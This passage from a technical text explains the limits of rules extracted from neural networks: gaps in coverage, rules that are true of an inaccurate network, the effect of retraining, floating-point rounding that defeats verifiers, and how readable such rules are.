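Temperatures outside the interval from 34 to 66 can also be safe. Reading the rule as "safe only if the temperature is between 34 and 66" would make 25 degrees unsafe, and would be wrong for about a third of all temperatures. The rule does imply that any temperature the network classifies as unsafe lies outside the interval.

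Giving an uncovered input the class of the nearest rule can also produce errors, because a box ends where the proof or the search stopped, which may be far from where the class changes. With only the "safe" rule, this method labels every temperature "safe", including 10 degrees, which the network classifies as "unsafe". Errors can remain with more rules. Forward propagation also proves that the class is "unsafe" from 0 to 16 degrees. The nearest rule to 20 degrees is then the "unsafe" one, 4 degrees away, but the network classifies 20 degrees as "safe". The "unsafe" box stops less than one degree short of the change, and the "safe" box stops 17 degrees short.

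More boxes can fill most of the gap. The same test certifies the interval from 19 to 34 degrees as safe, which leaves only the temperatures between 16 and 19 uncovered on that side. Uncovered inputs are typically near class boundaries, as they are here. A box around such an input has to stop before it reaches the other class, so it has little room to grow. The output is also close to the threshold there, so even slightly loose bounds prevent a proof. With two or more inputs, a slanted boundary leaves further gaps that boxes can't fill.

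Unfortunately, people often need the most help near the boundary between classes. A one-degree thermometer error doesn't matter at 50 degrees, but it can change the class at 17.

### Warning the user

When an input lies outside every box, the network still gives it a class, but no rule guarantees that similar inputs get the same one. A program that uses extracted rules can warn the user, refuse to answer, pass the case to a person, or try to grow a new box around the input.

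Warnings are useful only if they are rare enough for people to take seriously. In the temperature example, a program with only the first rule would give a warning for about half of the temperatures that the network classifies as safe. Even with Thrun's 10,000 rules for the robot arm, about one in six random joint positions would trigger a warning.

Rule coverage also does not show whether an input resembles the training data. Suppose the temperature network's training examples all lay between 10 and 70 degrees. Forward propagation still proves that the network classifies every temperature from 84 to 100 as "unsafe", so 95 degrees triggers no warning, although no training example was close to it. A temperature of 18 degrees may trigger a warning even if it was common in training. A program that should warn about unfamiliar inputs therefore needs a separate check against the training data.

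*Reliable estimation of a neural network's domain of validity* (Adam, Karras and colleagues, 2015) uses intervals to map the whole region where a network gives a clear enough answer. It uses the splitting search that Adam and Likas later applied to single inputs. The search labels a box feasible if its outputs are certain to lie in the target range, infeasible if they are certain to lie outside it, and indeterminate if the bounds don't prove either.

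For the temperature network, we could require an output between 0.8 and 1 instead of anything above 0.5. The domain of validity for "safe" then runs from about 30 to 70 degrees. A program could accept temperatures in the feasible boxes and give a warning elsewhere. Unlike a single rule, this map separates the inputs that fail the requirement from those that the method couldn't decide. Adam and Likas point out that this distinction matters when the method finds no feasible values. If there are no indeterminate intervals either, no input value gives the required output. Any indeterminate intervals that remain may contain suitable values that the method was too coarse to find.

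The amount of computation limits this approach to networks with few inputs. Adam and Likas call it "intolerable" for medium to large numbers of inputs, such as 10, so they varied only one input at a time. The word "validity" can also mislead, because it refers to the strength of the network's output, and a network can give an output of 0.95 and be wrong.

### True rules about a wrong network

Thrun's "safe" rules for the robot arm depend on the height the network predicts for the tip. He calls the network's model of the arm "considerably accurate" but gives no error figure. If the network places the tip 2 cm too high, a position with a predicted height of 1 cm is 1 cm below the table's surface. The rule that covers this position is true of the network, but following it could damage the robot.

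One remedy is to prove a stricter rule. If the network never overestimates the height by more than 2 cm, a box in which the predicted height is always at least 2 cm contains only positions that are actually safe. But the 2 cm limit also needs a justification. A test set shows the largest error among the positions tested, and the error may be larger elsewhere. For a robot arm, engineers can calculate the true height from the lengths and angles of its parts and compare it with the network's prediction. But people usually train a network because they have no such formula for the task.

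In Thrun's experiment, "safe" describes only the height of the arm's tip, so the label doesn't rule out the elbow hitting the table or the tip hitting an object on the table.

Better proof methods can produce less accurate rules. Suppose the safe temperatures are actually 20 to 80 degrees, so the network is wrong from 17 to 20 and from 80 to 83. The rule for 34 to 66 degrees includes neither of these ranges. Thrun's test can prove a rule for 17 to 83 degrees, which includes both. If temperatures are evenly spread, this wider rule is 91% accurate, compared with 100% for the narrower one. Networks that have learned a task well make many of their mistakes near the boundary, so rules that extend closer to it tend to include more of them.

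### Combinations that never occur

A box allows every combination of the values within its limits, including some that are rare or impossible. Imagine a medical network with this rule:

if height is between 1.5 and 2 metres and weight is between 45 and 110 kilograms, then low risk

Both ranges are ordinary, but the box includes a person who is 2 metres tall and weighs 45 kilograms. Someone like that is probably seriously ill. If the training data contained no such patients, the network is extrapolating from other patients. The proof guarantees that the network will answer "low risk", but not that any data supports that answer.

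Large boxes almost always contain regions without training examples. Dividing the range of each of the robot arm's five joint angles into ten parts gives 100,000 cells, so Thrun's 8,192 training examples leave more than 91% of the cells empty. A network can fill in these gaps reasonably well for a robot arm, because the height of the tip changes smoothly with the angles, but a patient's risk may change much more abruptly.

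Counting the training examples in each box would show readers how much evidence supports a rule. Excluding unrealistic combinations before the proof would also help. Since validity interval analysis accepts any linear condition, the medical rule could require the weight in kilograms to be at least 80 times the height in metres, minus 90, which sets a minimum of 70 kilograms for someone 2 metres tall. The rule would be slightly harder to read, but it would no longer cover the person who weighs 45 kilograms, and it may be possible to widen the other limits.

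### Changing the network

Thrun describes a proved rule as one that "holds true for the network at hand". Retraining the network changes its weights, so the proof no longer applies. The rule may still be true, but it needs a new proof.

Suppose retraining changes the output unit's bias in the temperature network from −2 to −2.1 and nothing else. The rule for 17 to 83 degrees becomes false, because the output at 17 degrees falls from 0.504 to 0.479. The rule for 34 to 66 degrees is still true, and Thrun's test can still prove it, but forward propagation no longer can, because its lower bound on the output unit's net input falls from 0.071 to −0.029. Rules that extend almost to the boundary are the most likely to become false after a small change.

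Checking the old rules is usually faster than searching for new ones, because each old box needs only one proof attempt, while the original search needed one for every change to a box. If an attempt fails, the search can shrink that box until the proof succeeds again.

Compressing a network has the same effect as retraining it. Engineers often quantise a network, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits so that it runs faster. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) notes that verifiers designed for ordinary computer arithmetic don't necessarily work for quantised networks.

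### Rounding errors

Even when the weights stay the same, the network that runs on a computer differs slightly from the one in the proof. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers normally use floating-point numbers and round the result of every operation to the nearest number they can store. The common 32-bit format has about seven significant digits.

These errors are usually tiny, but they can change the class of an input very close to the boundary. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to find false guarantees for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. They darkened an image until the verifier could barely certify that small changes wouldn't alter its class, and used the verifier to find the allowed change that brought the image closest to another class. Then they made random changes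 of about one part in five million until rounding errors pushed the image over the boundary.

The result also depended on the software and hardware. Jia and Rinard tested five ways of computing the same network, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. Each produced different rounding errors, so they had to search each one separately for counterexamples.

The box-growing search can create the same situation without an attacker. It widens a box until the proof is about to fail, so if the test is accurate, some inputs in the finished box may lie extremely close to the boundary. Requiring a margin is a simple precaution, for example by proving that the output is at least 0.501 instead of 0.5. For an ordinary small network, this makes the box only slightly smaller.

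A fixed margin isn't enough if someone has tampered with the weights. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) demonstrated this with a certifier that bounds how fast the network's scores can change. It guarantees that the class stays the same within a distance ε of an input if the winning score leads every other score by more than L × ε, where L is a bound on how fast the lead can shrink. The certifier's own calculations are exact, and earlier researchers had formally proved it correct for networks that use exact arithmetic.

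For three normally trained image networks, Murray found false guarantees only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances normally used for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, his search found no counterexample for any certified test image. He then added one million to the activation of every unit in the digit network's last hidden layer and changed the output biases to cancel the effect. With exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so a computer that adds one million to 3.14 stores 1,000,003.125. Subtracting the million again gives 3.125, and the lost 0.015 may change the class.

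The altered network was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before the change. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. With similar changes to the other two networks, he found counterexamples for 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. These are minimum figures, because the search may have missed other counterexamples.

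A verifier can give false guarantees even without tampering. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* reports them for unaltered test images, whereas Jia and Rinard had to adjust the brightness of theirs first. But tampering makes the problem easier to exploit. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* describes networks built so that rounding errors mislead a verifier, which matters to anyone who uses one to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source.

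A sound method has to allow for rounding in both the verifier's calculation and the network's. For the verifier, it is enough to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The network's calculation requires a bound on how far its outputs can differ from the exact ones. Murray developed a certifier that accounts for both kinds of rounding. It rejects every guarantee for which he found a counterexample, and it takes only milliseconds per input. ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, proved almost nothing on four of the five image networks he tried, because it had to allow for so much error in its own 32-bit calculations.

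Murray's theory doesn't cover the logistic units in Thrun's networks. It requires transfer functions that a computer can apply without rounding, such as ReLU, but a computer can only approximate the exponential in the logistic function.

Another approach is to analyse the program that runs the network instead of a mathematical description of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 such problems. ESBMC, in its basic setting, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC solved more than twice as many, but reported between 25 and 121 violations that didn't exist, depending on how it modelled the mathematical functions. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of certifying between 10 and 27 false properties.

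*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a more encouraging theoretical result. For any classifier whose answers stay the same under small changes to certain inputs, some floating-point network gives the same answers on those inputs, and plain interval arithmetic can prove that the network's answers are stable under those changes. The theorem covers most common transfer functions, including the logistic function. It doesn't contradict the earlier theorem about three points on a line, which assumes exact arithmetic. The output of a ReLU network with exact arithmetic can't jump from one value to another, but rounding makes such jumps possible, and the proof uses them.

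The theorem doesn't help with an already trained network. Hwang and colleagues build their network from parts that each recognise one box of inputs, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a similar network.

### Exact rules and readable rules

A set of rules can be completely correct and still explain very little. Reading 10,000 rules at ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours, and the reader would probably not remember enough to describe the network afterwards. A few approximate rules may be more helpful. For the class x1 + x2 ≤ 1, covering 99% of the inputs takes 99 boxes, but "C if the inputs add up to at most about 1" is more informative. "C unless both inputs are low or both are high" is a good description of the exclusive-or network, even without an exact limit for "low".

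Readers may forget that an approximate rule has exceptions. An extraction program could give them both a short approximate description of the network and a list of the boxes where that description is certain to match the network.

For images, even a single exact rule can be hard to understand. When each pixel of a handwritten digit is a separate input, as in Zilke's example, a rule might require one pixel to be between 20% and 30% white, the next between 70% and 80%, and so on. These limits don't describe the two loops that make the digit an 8. If someone moves the digit one pixel to the right, it is still clearly an 8, but many pixels along its edges switch between black and white. The rule no longer covers the new image, even if the network still classifies it correctly.

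Thrun doubted that any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into accurate and compact sets of rules. He wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and that symbolic rules might not suit a complex network. Slanted boundaries support part of his doubt, because even a simple one can take an enormous number of boxes to describe. A richer rule language can sometimes help. For example, one m-of-n rule can replace many ordinary rules. But a network may have learned something that has no short description in any language people use.

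His doubt applies to describing a whole network, which a safety check doesn't have to do. A robot could move freely inside the certified boxes and use a slower check or ask for help outside them. Nobody needs to read the rules for this, because a computer can compare a position with 10,000 boxes in a fraction of a second.

Running the network would classify a single position even faster, but a box covers all the positions between its limits. If two positions lie in the same box, so does every position the arm passes through on the way, as long as each joint stays between its starting and final angles. A box also allows for measurement errors. Thrun's largest reported rule requires the second joint's angle to be at most 90.5°, so if the sensor can be off by 2°, any reading up to 88.5° is certain to meet that condition. The rule covers only a small part of the joint positions, but that may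 be enough if the robot's usual movements lie within that part and the network's predictions there are accurate.
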